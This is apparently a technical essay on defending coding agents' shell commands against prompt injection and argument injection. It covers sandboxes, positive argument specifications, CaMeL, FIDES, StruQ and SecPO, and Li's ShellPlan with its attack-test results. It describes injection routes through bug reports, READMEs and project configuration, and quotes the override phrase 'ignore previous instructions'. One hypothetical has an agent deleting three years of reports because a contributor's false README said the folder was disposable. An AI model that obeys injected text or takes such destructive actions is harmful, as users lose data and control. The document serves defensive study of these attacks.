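The argument list for `find` contains most of an argument list for `grep`. To check it, a program has to find where the inner command begins and ends, then apply the rules for `grep` to that part. `xargs` is harder to check because it builds part of the inner command from its input. The GNU manual's example is `xargs grep typedef < file-list`, which searches every file named in `file-list`. A checker receives only `xargs`, `grep` and `typedef`, but `grep` also receives the names in the file. If one of those names begins with a hyphen, `grep` may treat it as an option.

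`xargs` has its own quoting rules, which apply even when no shell is involved. By default it splits its input at spaces and gives quotation marks a special meaning, so a file called `O'Brien.txt` makes it stop with an error about an unmatched quote.

### Environment and configuration

A program's behaviour also depends on its environment, which `execve` passes along with the arguments and from which many programs read settings. GNU's *grep* (2023), the manual for version 3.11, describes the variables that affect `grep`. Older versions also took extra options from `GREP_OPTIONS`, so an argument list without `-v` could still run a reversed search. GNU removed that feature in version 3.6, in 2020. `PATH` has a larger effect, because it lists the directories in which a caller looks for `grep`. If an untrusted directory comes first, the caller can start a different program.

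Configuration files act in much the same way, and a checker is less likely to look at them. The data transfer tool `curl` reads settings from a file called `.curlrc` in the user's home directory, and Git reads `.gitconfig`. NVIDIA's *Practical Security Guidance for Sandboxing Agentic Workflows and Managing Execution Risk* warns that an attacker who can change these files can redirect sensitive data. Git's configuration can also name programs for Git to start, such as the one that displays differences between file versions.

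A caller can deal with part of this by starting each program with its full path and a small, fixed environment, and some programs have an option to ignore the user's configuration. Files inside a project are harder to exclude because the work depends on them. When a developer runs `npm test`, npm reads the test command from the project's `package.json` file and passes it to a shell. The argument list contains only `npm` and `test`, but the shell command comes from whoever last edited the file.

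Coding agents add configuration files of their own. NVIDIA's guidance mentions instruction files that shape the model's behaviour, hooks that run shell commands on certain events, and project settings that can list allowed and forbidden commands. A stranger who gets a hook into a shared repository can affect everyone who clones it. The guidance therefore says an agent must never be able to edit these files, even with the user's approval in the editor.

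### Positive specifications

A positive specification describes the options and operands a program may be given and refuses all others. It applies MITRE's advice to accept only "known good" input, but to a whole argument list. For a search of a project with `grep`, a specification might contain the following:

| Part | Permitted |
|---|---|
| Program | `/usr/bin/grep`, GNU version 3.11 |
| Options without a value | `-r`, `-n`, `-i`, `-l`, `-F`, `-v` |
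| Options with a value | `-e` with any text (required), `-C` with a whole number |
| Operands | One or more paths inside the project |
| Environment | Fixed values for `PATH` and the language settings |

Requiring `-e` makes every operand a path, so the checker never has to work out which string is the pattern. The table omits `-f`, which reads patterns from a file, because its value is another path that would need its own rule. The table doesn't cover symbolic links, which are files that point to other locations. A path inside the project can be one, so the checker also has to find out where each path leads.

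The POSIX guidelines make such a specification much easier to apply. They say that each option should be a single letter or digit after a hyphen, that options without values can share a hyphen, that a value should not be optional, and that options should come before operands. The standard function `getopt` parses lists by these rules. The Open Group explains that it takes a string of permitted letters, with a colon after each one that needs a value. The options in the table become `rnilFve:C:`. Given the list `-rnC`, `2`, `-e`, `TODO`, `src`, the function proceeds as follows:

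1. It accepts `r` and `n`, which need no values.
2. It accepts `C`, which needs one. Nothing is left in that string, so it takes the next string, `2`.
3. It accepts `e` and takes `TODO` as its value.
4. It reaches `src`, which has no hyphen, and stops. The rest of the list is operands.

If the specification omitted the colon after `C`, the function would treat `2` as the first operand and stop parsing options there. The checker would then treat `-e` and `TODO` as paths, while `grep` would parse them as an option and a pattern. This is a parser differential, and it occurs even though both programs received a correctly separated list.

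The guidelines describe how future programs should behave, and The Open Group admits that some standard utilities don't follow them. GNU programs add long options such as `--include`, which the guidelines don't cover and which GNU's conventions let users shorten. `find` has its own expression syntax, and Git has a separate set of options for each subcommand. Anyone writing a specification has to read each program's manual, work out what every option does, and note which ones take a path, a command or a piece of code.

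When a new release adds an option, the specification rejects it until somebody has reviewed it, which adds work but is fairly safe. Changes like the one to `git grep` are more dangerous because the same strings take on a different meaning. A database avoids this problem because the same program parses and runs the statement, so an upgrade changes both steps together.

Listing forbidden options takes less effort at the start but can leave gaps, as the history of GitPython shows. This Python library starts Git with an argument list and, to prevent argument injection, keeps a list of Git options that can be used to run other commands. In July 2026, GitLab's *GHSA-956x-8gvw-wg5v* (2026) reported that the library applied its list only to commands that use the network, leaving several others unguarded. In August, OSV's *CVE-2026-67325* (2026) reported that the list contained only full option names,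 although Git also accepts shortened ones. Docker's *GHSA-r9mr-m37c-5fr3* counts four earlier ways around the list and describes a fifth.

Part of the trouble was that GitPython checked its own reconstruction of the options and then built the real argument list in a different way. One fix proposed in the Docker advisory is to check the finished list instead. MITRE recommends more generally that programs validate input after combining it from all its sources. Checking the finished list is as necessary with a positive specification as with a blocklist, but a positive specification would have rejected the shortened names even if nobody had thought of them.

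### Test runners and sandboxes

Even a complete set of specifications is of little use for some of the commands that coding agents use most. For example, `pytest`, which runs a Python project's tests, often needs no options or operands, so its argument list is just the string `pytest`. The program looks for files with names like `test_orders.py`, loads them and runs the tests in them. Those tests can do anything Python can do, such as delete files or contact a server.

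The harness can't determine what code `pytest` will run by checking its arguments, because the code is in the project. The agent may have just written the test with a file-editing tool, or a stranger may have contributed it. Similarly, `make` runs the commands in a project's `Makefile`, and many package managers run scripts that come with the packages they install. The closest database equivalent would be a stored procedure that any contributor could rewrite, and binding the values in the call wouldn't control what the procedure does.

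An agent that refused to run project code would be nearly useless for programming because it couldn't test its changes. NVIDIA's guidance says that coding tools "perform arbitrary code execution by design". It also says that a harness can inspect a command and its arguments before the command starts, but can't see or control what the new process does once it is running.

A sandbox such as Seatbelt on macOS or Bubblewrap on Linux works without interpreting the command, because the operating system's kernel handles every request to open a file or make a network connection. The kernel applies the same limits to `pytest`, to the tests it runs and to any program those tests start. Suppose a stranger's test tries to read the user's login keys from the home directory and send them away. `pytest` passes the argument check, but the kernel can refuse to open the keys or, if it allows that, refuse the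 connection.

NVIDIA's team considers three limits mandatory: no network access except to approved destinations, no writing outside the project's folder, and no writing to configuration files anywhere. It also recommends blocking reads outside the project. These priorities come from the team's experience attacking such systems, and the guidance includes no measurements of how much each limit prevents.

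Sandboxes also have gaps. Many share the host machine's kernel, so a kernel flaw can let a program escape, which is why NVIDIA recommends a virtual machine. Passwords and access tokens in the environment may be visible to everything inside the sandbox. Some products also run hooks and other helper programs outside the sandbox.

The guidance seems to go too far in suggesting that limits like these should make command blocklists redundant except as a backup. Like a database account with restricted privileges, a sandbox controls what a program can reach, regardless of what the user wanted. Deleting a week of unsaved work inside the project breaks none of the three mandatory limits, and neither does an unrequested push to an approved server. A malicious test left in the project can also run outside the sandbox, with all of the developer's permissions, if the developer later runs `pytest` in an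 ordinary terminal.

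## Which part of a command is untrusted when a model writes all of it?

Once a model has read untrusted text, the harness has to treat every word of the model's next command as possibly chosen by whoever wrote that text, because the finished command doesn't show which words the text influenced. A positive specification can block a bad option, and a sandbox can block access to a forbidden file, but both apply the same rules regardless of where the command came from.

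### The premises behind a parameterized query

The protection that a parameterized query gives rests on three premises:

1. A trusted programmer writes the template before any outsider's text arrives.
2. The outsider controls only the values.
3. The database keeps the template and the values apart.

All of them hold for the shop's surname search. The programmer wrote the query before any visitor typed a name, and the website can identify exactly which characters came from the visitor and sends them separately from the query.

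Suppose a user asks a coding agent why refunds are failing. The agent reads the code, some error output and a bug report from a stranger, and asks the harness to run `pytest tests/test_orders.py -k refund`, where `-k` selects tests by name. The same model chose the program, the option and both values.

Even if the model is as skilled and well-meaning as the programmer, the first premise fails because the model writes each command after reading everything in its prompt, including the stranger's report.

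The second premise fails because nothing confines the stranger's influence to the values. A report claiming that the project has switched to another test runner could change which program the command runs. The harness can't pick out the affected words afterwards, since a path copied from the report looks the same as a path the user typed. Costa, Köpf and colleagues (2025), in *Securing AI Agents with Information-Flow Control*, label data by whether its source is trusted. By default, whatever a model writes takes the least trusted label among everything it has read. Under that rule, one stranger's comment makes every later command entirely untrusted. The paper mentions research into finding which messages influenced a response, which could allow narrower labels.

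The third premise partly holds. `execve` still passes `pytest`, the path, `-k` and `refund` as separate strings. But the boundary in a prepared statement is useful because different people write the query and supply the values, whereas here the model wrote the whole command.

Binding values doesn't protect a database either when a model writes the query template. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) describes such a case, an agent that answers questions about a company's data by writing its own SQL. The paper relies instead on the database's access rights and on a design that keeps query results away from the model. Replacing the shell therefore wouldn't remove the problem, which comes from the model writing the whole command.

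### The confusable deputy

David C of the NCSC thinks that comparing prompt injection with SQL injection is dangerous because it suggests that a similar cure exists. A database engine carries out instructions, and it stores data or uses it in queries. Parameterized queries enforce that distinction. A language model has no such distinction to enforce, because it predicts the next token, which is a word or part of a word, from all the text so far. David C concludes that developers may never be able to prevent prompt injection as fully as SQL injection.

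David C prefers to call the model an "inherently confusable deputy". A confused deputy is a program that someone with few privileges tricks into using its greater privileges for them. For example, a website might let one customer delete another's account, which its programmer could fix with one extra check. David C argues that no such check can fix a model, so designers should reduce the likelihood and impact of an attack, and avoid using a model where they can't accept the remaining risk.

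David C's argument is weakest where it moves from "no inherent distinction" to "never". A computer's memory doesn't inherently separate code from data either, and he cites a processor feature that tags memory by purpose and enforces the tags. Engineers can add a distinction if something other than the data enforces it. Nobody has yet shown how to do that inside a language model for every possible input, and David C says only that full prevention may be impossible. His argument describes the evidence so far well, but it doesn't prove "never".

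Part of his advice concerns only the model. He recommends marking external text as data, which makes attacks harder, and warns against filtering phrases such as "ignore previous instructions", because an attacker can reword them endlessly. This advice doesn't affect how a finished command is handled, because ordinary software does that. An argument list keeps a semicolon literal whether or not an attacker has fooled the model.

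Two of his conclusions do apply to commands. The first is to assume that a successful injection does as much damage as giving the attacker direct access to the tools. For an unrestricted shell tool, that means access to the developer's whole account. The second, which follows from the first, is that the limits on a command should be deterministic and not depend on a model's judgement. This supports both positive specifications and sandboxes.

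*Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models* (2026) gives some evidence for this. It tested nine defences with more than 20,000 attacks, using a program that revised its injections over hundreds of rounds. Every defence that relied on the model to protect itself eventually broke. A check in ordinary application code that examined each response before the user saw it let nothing through in 15,000 attacks. The defences were guarding secrets, though, and a program can recognise a known secret much more easily than a harmful command.

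David C also cites a rule from a discussion between Simon Willison and Baibhav Bista. Under this rule, a model's privileges drop to those of any party whose text it processes. The stranger who filed the bug report has no privileges on the developer's machine, so a coding agent that followed the rule strictly could read the report but not act on it. Researchers have tried three ways to let the agent act, each of which restores part of the trusted template.

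### Commands written by a person in advance

The simplest way is for a person to write the commands and for the model to choose among them. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call this the action-selector pattern, and suggest that the prepared actions can contain placeholders for the model to fill. A harness might hold these:

```python
templates = {
    "search": lambda text: ["grep", "-rn", "-e", text, "--", "src"],
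    "delete": lambda path: ["rm", "-r", "--", path],
    "test":   lambda: ["pytest"],
}
```

The model returns a name and, where needed, a value. The harness looks up the name and builds the argument list. This resembles a stored procedure, whose caller supplies a name and arguments but can't change the body. The model can't add a second command or an option because its output has no place for one. With a type such as `LiteralString`, a type checker could also check that no text from the model gets into the templates.

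This restores the first and third premises but not quite the second, because a stranger may influence which template the model picks as well as the values. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe the pattern as trivially immune to injection, but only because the model never sees the results of its actions. A coding agent has to read its search results to be useful, and a stranger's note in them can then affect its next choice.

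Even then, the templates limit the damage to what a stranger can do by running them in any order with any values, so whoever writes them has to consider combinations. A template that saves a file and one that runs the tests look harmless separately, but together they let a stranger run any Python code, because the saved file can be a test. Writing templates also takes a lot of work, and the agent loses much of its flexibility.

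### Plans fixed before the agent reads untrusted text

A model can write the template itself, as a programmer would, if it finishes before any outsider's text arrives. In the pattern Beurer-Kellner and colleagues call plan-then-execute, the model lists its actions after reading the user's request and before reading anything else. If the user wants today's schedule sent to their boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email the result to the boss's address. Text hidden in a calendar entry can't add a step to that plan.

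Limiting an assistant to a fixed list of programs doesn't limit the arguments it passes to them. In the paper's example, an assistant that organises files commits to using only `find` and `mv`, but a malicious file could still cause it to search for sensitive documents and move them to a public network drive.

CaMeL, which Debenedetti and colleagues at Google and ETH Zurich published in 2025, fixes more in advance. As Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe it, the model writes a complete program, which may call tools and also other models that have no tools. For a user who wants a summary of the TODO notes, such a program might be:

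```
notes   = search("TODO", "src")
summary = isolated_model("Summarise these notes", notes)
write_file("todo.txt", summary)
```

The planning model writes these lines after reading only the user's request, and ordinary software then runs them. The variables `notes` and `summary` work like the placeholder `$1`, since the program refers to their contents by name and the planning model never reads those contents. A hostile note could fool the isolated model into writing a false summary, but it couldn't change the file's name or add a fourth line. This design comes closest of all the agent designs to a parameterized query.

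According to *Optimizing Agent Planning for Security and Autonomy* (Kolluri, Sharma and colleagues, 2026), a CaMeL plan cannot depend on what the tools return while it runs. FIDES, which Costa and colleagues built at Microsoft, relaxes this restriction. Like CaMeL, it hides untrusted results in variables, but it lets the model read a variable's contents. Once the model does, everything it writes afterwards counts as untrusted, and the harness blocks consequential actions or refers them to a person.

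FIDES can apply different rules to different arguments. When the agent sends a message, for instance, the recipient must come from a trusted source, but the text may come from a web page. The model can also ask an isolated model about hidden data, with the answer limited to yes or no. A stranger who controls the data then controls only a single bit, which a policy might accept even for a consequential action.

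AgentDojo tests agents on banking, messaging, travel and office tasks, with injections planted in the data. FIDES stopped every AgentDojo attack when the policies were suitable. Designs of this kind have reduced task completion on AgentDojo by up to 30%, according to Kolluri and colleagues. Their planner, Prudentia, gives the model the policies so that it can plan around them. With OpenAI's o3-mini model, Prudentia completed 59.1% of the tasks without any human approval, against 50.1% for FIDES and 24.3% for an agent that had to ask before every consequential action.

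No attack on Prudentia succeeded in WASP, a test of agents that browse imitations of GitLab and Reddit. Between 14.6% and 61.1% of attacks on an undefended agent succeeded, depending on the model and the site.

The zeros follow from the design if the labels and policies are right, but they come from tasks that suit the design. Costa and colleagues call a task data-independent if one sequence of actions solves it whatever the data contains. Both user tasks in WASP, commenting on a post and upvoting one, are data-independent. Debugging mostly isn't, because the error message determines which file to open and the file determines what to change. Neither benchmark measures how much programming an agent could finish under such rules.

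Labelling a software project is also difficult. If the harness trusts the whole project, it trusts every stranger whose contribution the maintainers accepted. If it trusts none of the project, the agent's commands become untrusted as soon as the agent opens a file. Labels for each author would be more precise, and Costa and colleagues' scheme allows a label to list everyone who could have written the data. Git records an author for each change, but anyone can enter any name, so a harness would need signed changes to rely on that record.

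The safest coding agent that Beurer-Kellner and colleagues consider never reads outside code or documentation directly. Instead, a model without tools converts that material into a strictly formatted description of the functions it offers, for example with names limited to 30 characters. The format leaves little room for an injection, but it also excludes explanations and examples.

*Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) applies a similar idea to bug fixing. The privileged agent works from a plan and a structured JSON summary. The researchers selected 180 bugs from popular Python packages and planted in each bug report an instruction to create an unrelated file. This tests the route a stranger is most likely to use, since anyone can file a report, but not hostile text in the project's own files, which an agent has to read to fix anything.

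### Training a model to keep two channels apart

The remaining approach tries to make the third premise hold inside the model. *StruQ* (Chen, Piet and colleagues, 2024) takes prepared statements as its precedent and proposes a two-part system in which programs send a model its instructions and its data as separate inputs.

The first is ordinary software that joins the inputs into one text, with reserved markers showing where the data begins. It deletes any copy of those markers from the data, so an attacker can't forge the boundary. It repeats the deletion until nothing changes, because removing one marker can bring together the two halves of another. Anley's filter, which deleted apostrophes after checking for forbidden words, failed because deleting an apostrophe could join the two halves of a forbidden word.

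The second part is training. The researchers took a standard set of example tasks and left half of them unchanged. In a quarter of the tasks, they added an instruction from another task to the data. In the rest, they added a fake answer followed by a new instruction, as if the model had already finished its first task. The correct response was always the answer to the original instruction, so the model learned to ignore instructions in the data.

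The results were good against attacks that people had written by hand, of which 2% or fewer succeeded. They were much weaker against attacks that a program optimised for each input:

| Attack | Llama, untrained | Llama with StruQ | Mistral, untrained | Mistral with StruQ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fake answer using the real markers | 96% | 0% | 96% | 0% |
| Injection written and refined by another model | 97% | 9% | 100% | 36% |
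| Injection optimised using the model's internals | 97% | 58% | 99% | 56% |

Both were small models, and the injected instruction was only to print a word. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the system isn't fully secure. The software's boundary is as firm as the length field in a Bind message, but the model then reads the text on both sides of it and has only a learned tendency to treat the two differently.

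Kolluri and colleagues cite a later study that defeated StruQ every time, even when it was combined with training that ranks messages by their source, and got past twelve other defences about as easily. *Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (2026) compared fixed attacks with attacks that adjust to the defence. On one small model, the most successful attack of each type had an average success rate across defences of 21.7% for fixed attacks and 41.8% for adjusting ones. A defence can therefore look strong mainly because it was tested only against fixed attacks.

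The newest work in this line has narrowed the gap considerably. Chen, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *SecPO*, a paper with some of the same researchers as *StruQ*, began with their previous best model, which recent attacks had beaten more than 95% of the time. They found two faults in its training. It had practised only on weak attacks, and its training method also kept it close to the original, undefended model, to preserve its general ability. On an input with an injection, that meant staying close to a model that obeys injections. The new method uses a different target:

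> *P*target(response | input with injection) = *P*original(response | same input without injection)

The target is what the original model would have done with untampered data. The researchers can calculate it during training because they plant the injections themselves. They also trained the model against a program that searched for strong injections.

An attacker with 800 attempts at each AgentDojo task succeeded on 8.8% of tasks, down from 78.8% with the earlier model. The highest success rate across three attack methods was 13.3%. The model kept its performance on nine tests of ordinary ability.

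This is a large improvement and would stop many casual attacks on a coding agent, but it isn't a guarantee like that of a prepared statement, which holds however many times an attacker tries. The paper's problem definition also assumes that the agent has been told which text is untrusted, and it excludes cases where the agent should follow instructions in the data. Coding agents constantly meet such cases. For example, a project's README explains how to run the tests, and the user expects the agent to follow it.

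### Three guarantees and one wrong command

People who call a command "safe" may mean any of these:

- The command that runs is the command the harness checked.
- The command's values came from a source the user trusts.
- The user wanted the command.

A parameterized query nearly provides all three at once, because the database runs the same tree it parsed and a trusted programmer wrote everything in it except the values. With an agent, one of the three can be present without the others.

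Suppose a user tells a coding agent, "This project takes up too much disk space. Delete the generated files we don't need." The agent measures the folders and finds that `exports` is the largest. A README file inside it, which an outside contributor wrote, says that the build recreates this folder and that it is safe to delete. In fact `exports` holds the only copies of three years of reports. The model picks the `delete` template, and the harness builds this list:

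```
"rm", "-r", "--", "exports"
```

The command runs without a shell, satisfies a specification that allows `rm -r` on folders inside the project, and stays within the sandbox. It does what it appears to do and deletes the reports.

Training the model to ignore instructions in data wouldn't have helped, because the README contained a false statement and no instruction. A check on whether the action fits the user's task would probably have passed it too, since deleting a large generated folder is just what the user asked for. Changing the story a little changes which guarantees hold:

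| What happened | Run as checked? | Values from a trusted source? | Wanted by the user? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The contributor's README is wrong about `exports` | Yes | No | No |
| The README is right, and the folder really is disposable | Yes | No | Yes |
| The user says "delete the old exports", meaning last year's, and the model deletes them all | Yes | Yes | No |
| The user names a folder called `$old`. The checker approves `rm -r exports/$old`, but the shell replaces `$old` with nothing and deletes all of `exports` | No | Yes | No |

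Only the mistake in the last row comes from the shell. Li's proposed system, ShellPlan, addresses that kind of mistake by starting the approved command directly through `execve`.

Source labels would have stopped the first command, but also the second, which was fine. Neither measure addresses the third row, where no outsider was involved. Costa and colleagues point out that models misread their users even when all the data is trustworthy. Kolluri and colleagues accept that tracking sources can replace human approval only as a defence against attacks.

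The remaining safeguard is to ask the user, since only they know what they wanted. A prompt showing `rm -r -- exports` is accurate but omits why the agent chose that folder, and someone who has already approved twenty commands that morning may not question it. Kolluri and colleagues suggest that approval prompts should show where the data behind an action came from. If the prompt had said that the agent chose `exports` because of a contributor's README, the user would have had a reason to look inside the folder first.

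## Can a shell command be parsed once, checked, and run without a shell?

The checker and the shell each read a coding agent's command, whereas a database reads a query once and runs the tree it built. The closest counterpart for agents is ShellPlan, which Li proposed in November 2026 in the same preprint that describes the harnesses' approval checks. ShellPlan parses a command once into a data structure called a plan, checks the plan, and starts its programs through `execve` without passing the text to a shell.

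ShellPlan's design responds to tests in which Li ran commands through agents' own checkers and through Bash in an isolated container. All eight agents passed approved text to a shell that parsed it again, and each allowed some effects that its policy forbade. Some of these failures occurred because the checker and Bash split the text into commands differently. In others, both parsed the text into the same words, but a permitted program's own options made it write a file or start another program. ShellPlan therefore removes the second parse and checks each program's arguments. It leaves the operating system's sandbox unchanged so that approving a command can never loosen it.

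### A strict subset of Bash

ShellPlan doesn't try to support all of Bash, and earlier work on shells suggests why. Greenberg and Blatt (2019), in *Executable formal semantics for the POSIX shell*, wrote a mathematical definition of the shell that also runs as a working shell, called Smoosh. They say the shell is hard to model because of its many system calls, such as `execve`, and because of expansion, which has four stages and seven components in the POSIX standard. One of those components, command substitution, runs another command while the shell is expanding a word.

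The standard also leaves gaps. Greenberg and Blatt counted 70 places relevant to the shell where it calls behaviour "unspecified" and 17 where it calls it "undefined". They also found bugs in Bash, three other shells, the standard itself and its official tests. A new implementation of the whole language inside an approval check would almost certainly have bugs too.

ShellPlan's compiler accepts simple commands, alone or joined in sequence, with conditions such as `&&`, or with pipes. Words may contain variables, file name patterns and command substitutions, and each substitution becomes a smaller plan inside the larger one. The compiler refers everything else to a person, including common shorthand such as the tilde for a home directory. Because it treats unfamiliar syntax as an allowlist would, a construct that Li didn't anticipate interrupts the user instead of running unchecked.

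### One pipeline, from text to processes

This relative of the TODO search contains a file name pattern, so it has something to expand:

```
grep -n TODO src/*.py | wc -l
```

Simplified, ShellPlan compiles it into this plan:

```
pipe
├── command
│   ├── program: grep
│   ├── words: -n, TODO, pattern src/*.py
│   └── redirections: none
└── command
    ├── program: wc
    ├── words: -l
    └── redirections: none
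```

Suppose the policy permits both programs and ShellPlan has a specification for each. It then works as follows:

1. It checks every command in the plan before running any of them. The options have to fit the specifications, and the plan may not set variables or redirect output in ways the policy forbids.
2. It replaces `src/*.py` with the names of the matching files, say `src/orders.py` and `src/refunds.py`.
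3. It checks the finished argument list against the specification again. It also confirms that the `grep` it is about to start lies outside the project, where a stranger couldn't have planted it.
4. It creates the pipe and starts both programs directly. `grep` receives `grep`, `-n`, `TODO`, `src/orders.py` and `src/refunds.py`, and `wc` receives `wc` and `-l`.

Bash would produce the same two lists. However, ShellPlan's last check examines the exact list that `grep` receives, while an ordinary checker examines only the pattern. This matters when expansion changes a command. If the pattern were `*` and the folder contained a file whose name began with a hyphen, `grep` might treat that name as an option, and ShellPlan would refuse any option outside the specification. When `$old` is empty, the list for `rm -r exports/$old` contains `exports/`, so a rule against deleting that folder could apply.

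The check limits what a command can do, but a permitted command can still do something unintended. If the specification permits `-v`, a file named `-v` could make a search return the lines that don't match, as it would in Bash.

Some words never reach the second check. If an unquoted variable contains an asterisk, Bash matches its value against file names, but ShellPlan stops with an error. ShellPlan also requires the program's name to be a literal word, so a command that takes the name from a variable goes to a person.

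### Redirections and the moment of opening

If the pipeline ended in `> todo.txt`, a read-only policy would refer it to a person, because such a policy allows output only to `/dev/null`, which discards whatever it receives. A second kind of policy permits writing inside the project. ShellPlan then has to deal with the possibility that another program could replace a folder with a symbolic link to somewhere else after the path is checked but before the file is opened.

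ShellPlan checks a file's path with the rest of the plan, and again when it opens the file. For the second check, it starts at the project's top folder and goes down one directory at a time without following symbolic links. It refuses to write to Git's data, which can contain settings that start programs. It also refuses to write to a file with more than one name, because another of those names may be outside the project.

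Li tested this by having another process repeatedly swap a folder for a link pointing outside the project while ShellPlan wrote to it. In 1,000 rounds, ShellPlan never wrote outside the project, but 741 rounds ended in errors that the code didn't handle. A finished product should handle those errors.

The same gap between approval and action appears in agents that don't use a shell. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (Santos-Grueiro, 2026) examined 17 patched flaws in three agent products. In twelve, the approval had never covered what the agent did, and in the other five, the approval remained in force after the facts behind it had changed. For agents that use a web browser, *The Verifiable Action Card* (2026) proposes recording the recipient and amount a person approved and comparing them with the request as it leaves the browser. ShellPlan applies the same principle to an argument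 list.

### Specifications for twenty programs

ShellPlan's specifications cover 20 core programs, mostly ones that read and display files. Each specification lists the permitted options, their values and the number of operands. The one for `sort`, for example, rejects the option that writes the result to a file. ShellPlan runs `sed`, which edits text according to a small script, in the program's own sandbox mode. This mode disables script commands that read or write other files or start programs.

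Checking a Git command's arguments isn't enough, so before starting Git, ShellPlan also reads the project's Git settings and compares each one with an allowlist. It refuses any pipeline in which another program could write files while Git is running, since that program could change the settings after the check.

A person must always approve commands that run shells, Python, `awk` or `xargs`, even if the developer's own policy allows them, because their arguments can contain further programs.

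An earlier prototype parsed each command once and avoided the shell but had no specifications. In a suite of 55 attacks that used permitted programs whose own arguments cause forbidden effects, it let 32 run without asking anyone. The finished version, which has specifications, let none of them run without asking.

### The single-interpretation theorem

Li states two theorems about ShellPlan. The single-interpretation theorem corresponds to the guarantee that a database runs the tree it parsed. In plain terms:

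If ShellPlan cannot compile a command, or the policy rejects the plan, ShellPlan starts none of the command's programs and opens none of its redirection targets. If the policy accepts the plan, ShellPlan directly starts only programs in the plan that have passed all checks and a few fixed, read-only test commands. No part of the command's text goes to a shell.

The test commands are the ones that inspect `sed` scripts and Git settings.

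The proof is by induction on how deeply the plan is nested. ShellPlan's code launches a plan's programs in only one place, and it runs the checks there first. The base case is a plan with no command substitutions. A command substitution contains a plan with fewer levels than the one around it, so if the claim holds for all shallower plans, it holds for the outer plan too.

The theorem covers only processes that ShellPlan starts directly, which limits it considerably. If a developer's policy allows `npm test`, npm still starts a shell to run the project's test command, but the theorem holds because ShellPlan didn't start that shell.

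The theorem also concerns a mathematical model, so it applies to the actual program only as far as the code follows the model. Li gives short sketches of the proofs and refers to an appendix that matches the full versions to lines of code, but the appendix is unpublished, so nobody outside has been able to check it. Santos-Grueiro's system for approving agents' actions has machine-checked proofs, in which software verifies every step. ShellPlan's proofs would be more convincing if they were machine-checked too.

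### The effect-containment theorem

The effect-containment theorem covers what the programs do after they start:

> If the policy accepts a plan in which every program has a specification, running the plan starts only its programs, the test commands, and helpers named in trusted configuration. Apart from what those helpers write, the only files that change are permitted redirection targets, temporary files made by `sort`, and an index that Git refreshes.

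This is close to what a user would want from a read-only mode. It depends on two assumptions that the single-interpretation theorem doesn't need.

ShellPlan trusts the environment variables it inherits, the user's configuration files and the programs installed outside the project. It assumes that an attacker controls only the text the agent reads and the files inside the project. This assumption holds for an attack through a stranger's bug report or a hostile README, but fails if an attacker has already changed the developer's `.gitconfig`, perhaps through an earlier command that ran without ShellPlan.

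The other assumption is that each of the 20 programs behaves as its specification says, reading its options the same way and writing no files beyond the listed exceptions. Most of the theorem's practical value depends on this, and one person wrote ShellPlan's specification for `grep`, a program that other people maintain.

Li tested the specifications against the installed programs, and for all 1,213 options they were right about whether the option takes the next word as its value. An earlier round had found nine mismatches. A separate test ran nine Git commands with each of the 85 permitted repository settings, and none started an unexpected program. These checks are thorough on the points they cover, but they don't test whether an option can write a file. Evidence on that comes from the attack suites and from replaying other agents' sessions.

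The theorem doesn't cover test runners. When Li added `pytest` to an otherwise read-only policy, 44 of the 398 commands that ShellPlan admitted changed files they shouldn't have, and all 44 were `pytest` runs. ShellPlan labels such commands as outside its specifications, so the harness can at least detect that the guarantee doesn't apply.

### Agreement with Bash

Neither theorem proves that ShellPlan does what Bash would have done, so Li tests this. ShellPlan matched Bash exactly in all 343 comparisons drawn from sessions in which other agents fixed real software bugs. Of the 434 commands it admitted from NL2Bash, a public collection, 407 matched exactly, and nearly all of the rest differed for reasons such as random output or a limit on output length.

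One difference was a genuine mistake, which disproved the prediction of no mismatches that Li had registered before the test. The command was of this kind:

```
echo "hello world" | echo test=$(cat)
```

In Bash, the `cat` inside the substitution copies its input from the pipe to its output, so the line prints `test=hello world`. ShellPlan connects that `cat` to `/dev/null` instead, so the line prints `test=`. The other known mismatch occurs when the working directory's path begins with two slashes. `pwd` prints both slashes in Bash but only one in ShellPlan.

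Both are ordinary bugs, much less dangerous than a parser differential between a checker and a shell. When ShellPlan misparses a command, it checks and runs the same wrong parse, so the policy still applies to what runs. The output can still mislead the agent, though. A model that receives `test=` may act as if a file is empty.

### Attack tests

In the largest test, Li submitted attack commands directly to ShellPlan, with no model involved. Under read-only policies, ShellPlan admitted none of 4,174 cases from six suites. The number is less informative than it looks, because the cases aren't a random sample of what attackers will try, and many are probably variations on the same idea.

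In a smaller test with working agents, ten language models each attempted nine tasks designed to produce a harmful command, under four arrangements. The three gates shared a policy that allowed 15 inspection commands and denied three others, including `rm`. No one was available to approve commands, so any command that a gate referred to a person failed.

| Defence | Successful attacks, of 90 | Median total delay per task |
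|---|---|---|
| None | 62 | 0 ms |
| An existing agent's checker | 56 | 2.11 ms |
| A language model as judge | 6 | 6,062 ms |
| ShellPlan | 0 | 1.28 ms |

The judge stopped most attacks but added about six seconds because it called a remote model. Its six misses are also harder to fix than a gap in a specification, since nobody can read a model's rule and correct it. ShellPlan missed no attacks, though Li's 95% confidence interval allows a true miss rate of up to 4.1%. A gate that refused everything would also miss none, but ShellPlan let the agents finish 74 of 100 harmless tasks, compared with 93 with no gate.

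A second agent test used five other kinds of disguised attack. Again, none succeeded in 250 runs with ShellPlan, compared with 146 successes in 250 runs without a gate. The two groups ran at different times on separate machines, which slightly weakens the comparison.

The replayed sessions are better evidence on whether commands admitted as read-only change files, because Li didn't write the commands and fixed the test's rules in advance. Of the 348 commands that ShellPlan admitted under a read-only policy, five changed a file. The file was Git's index each time, which the theorem already allows as an exception.

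Li also ran ShellPlan inside an unmodified commercial agent with the agent's own shell tool switched off. In 23 monitored runs, every process that ShellPlan's workers started matched either a logged request or one of the fixed test commands. However, the agent's own software ran Git at startup, before the model had done anything, and Git ran a program named in the project's settings. ShellPlan couldn't stop this because the command never passed through it, and any gate on a model's commands has the same limit.

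### Faults in earlier versions

Li reviewed the code line by line between versions and generated commands automatically to look for differences from Bash. The first review found 15 separate causes of error, eight of which affected security. The second review, done after the repairs, found 18, six of which affected security. Some of the security faults let a command write outside the project through a file with two names or a folder swapped for a link after the check.

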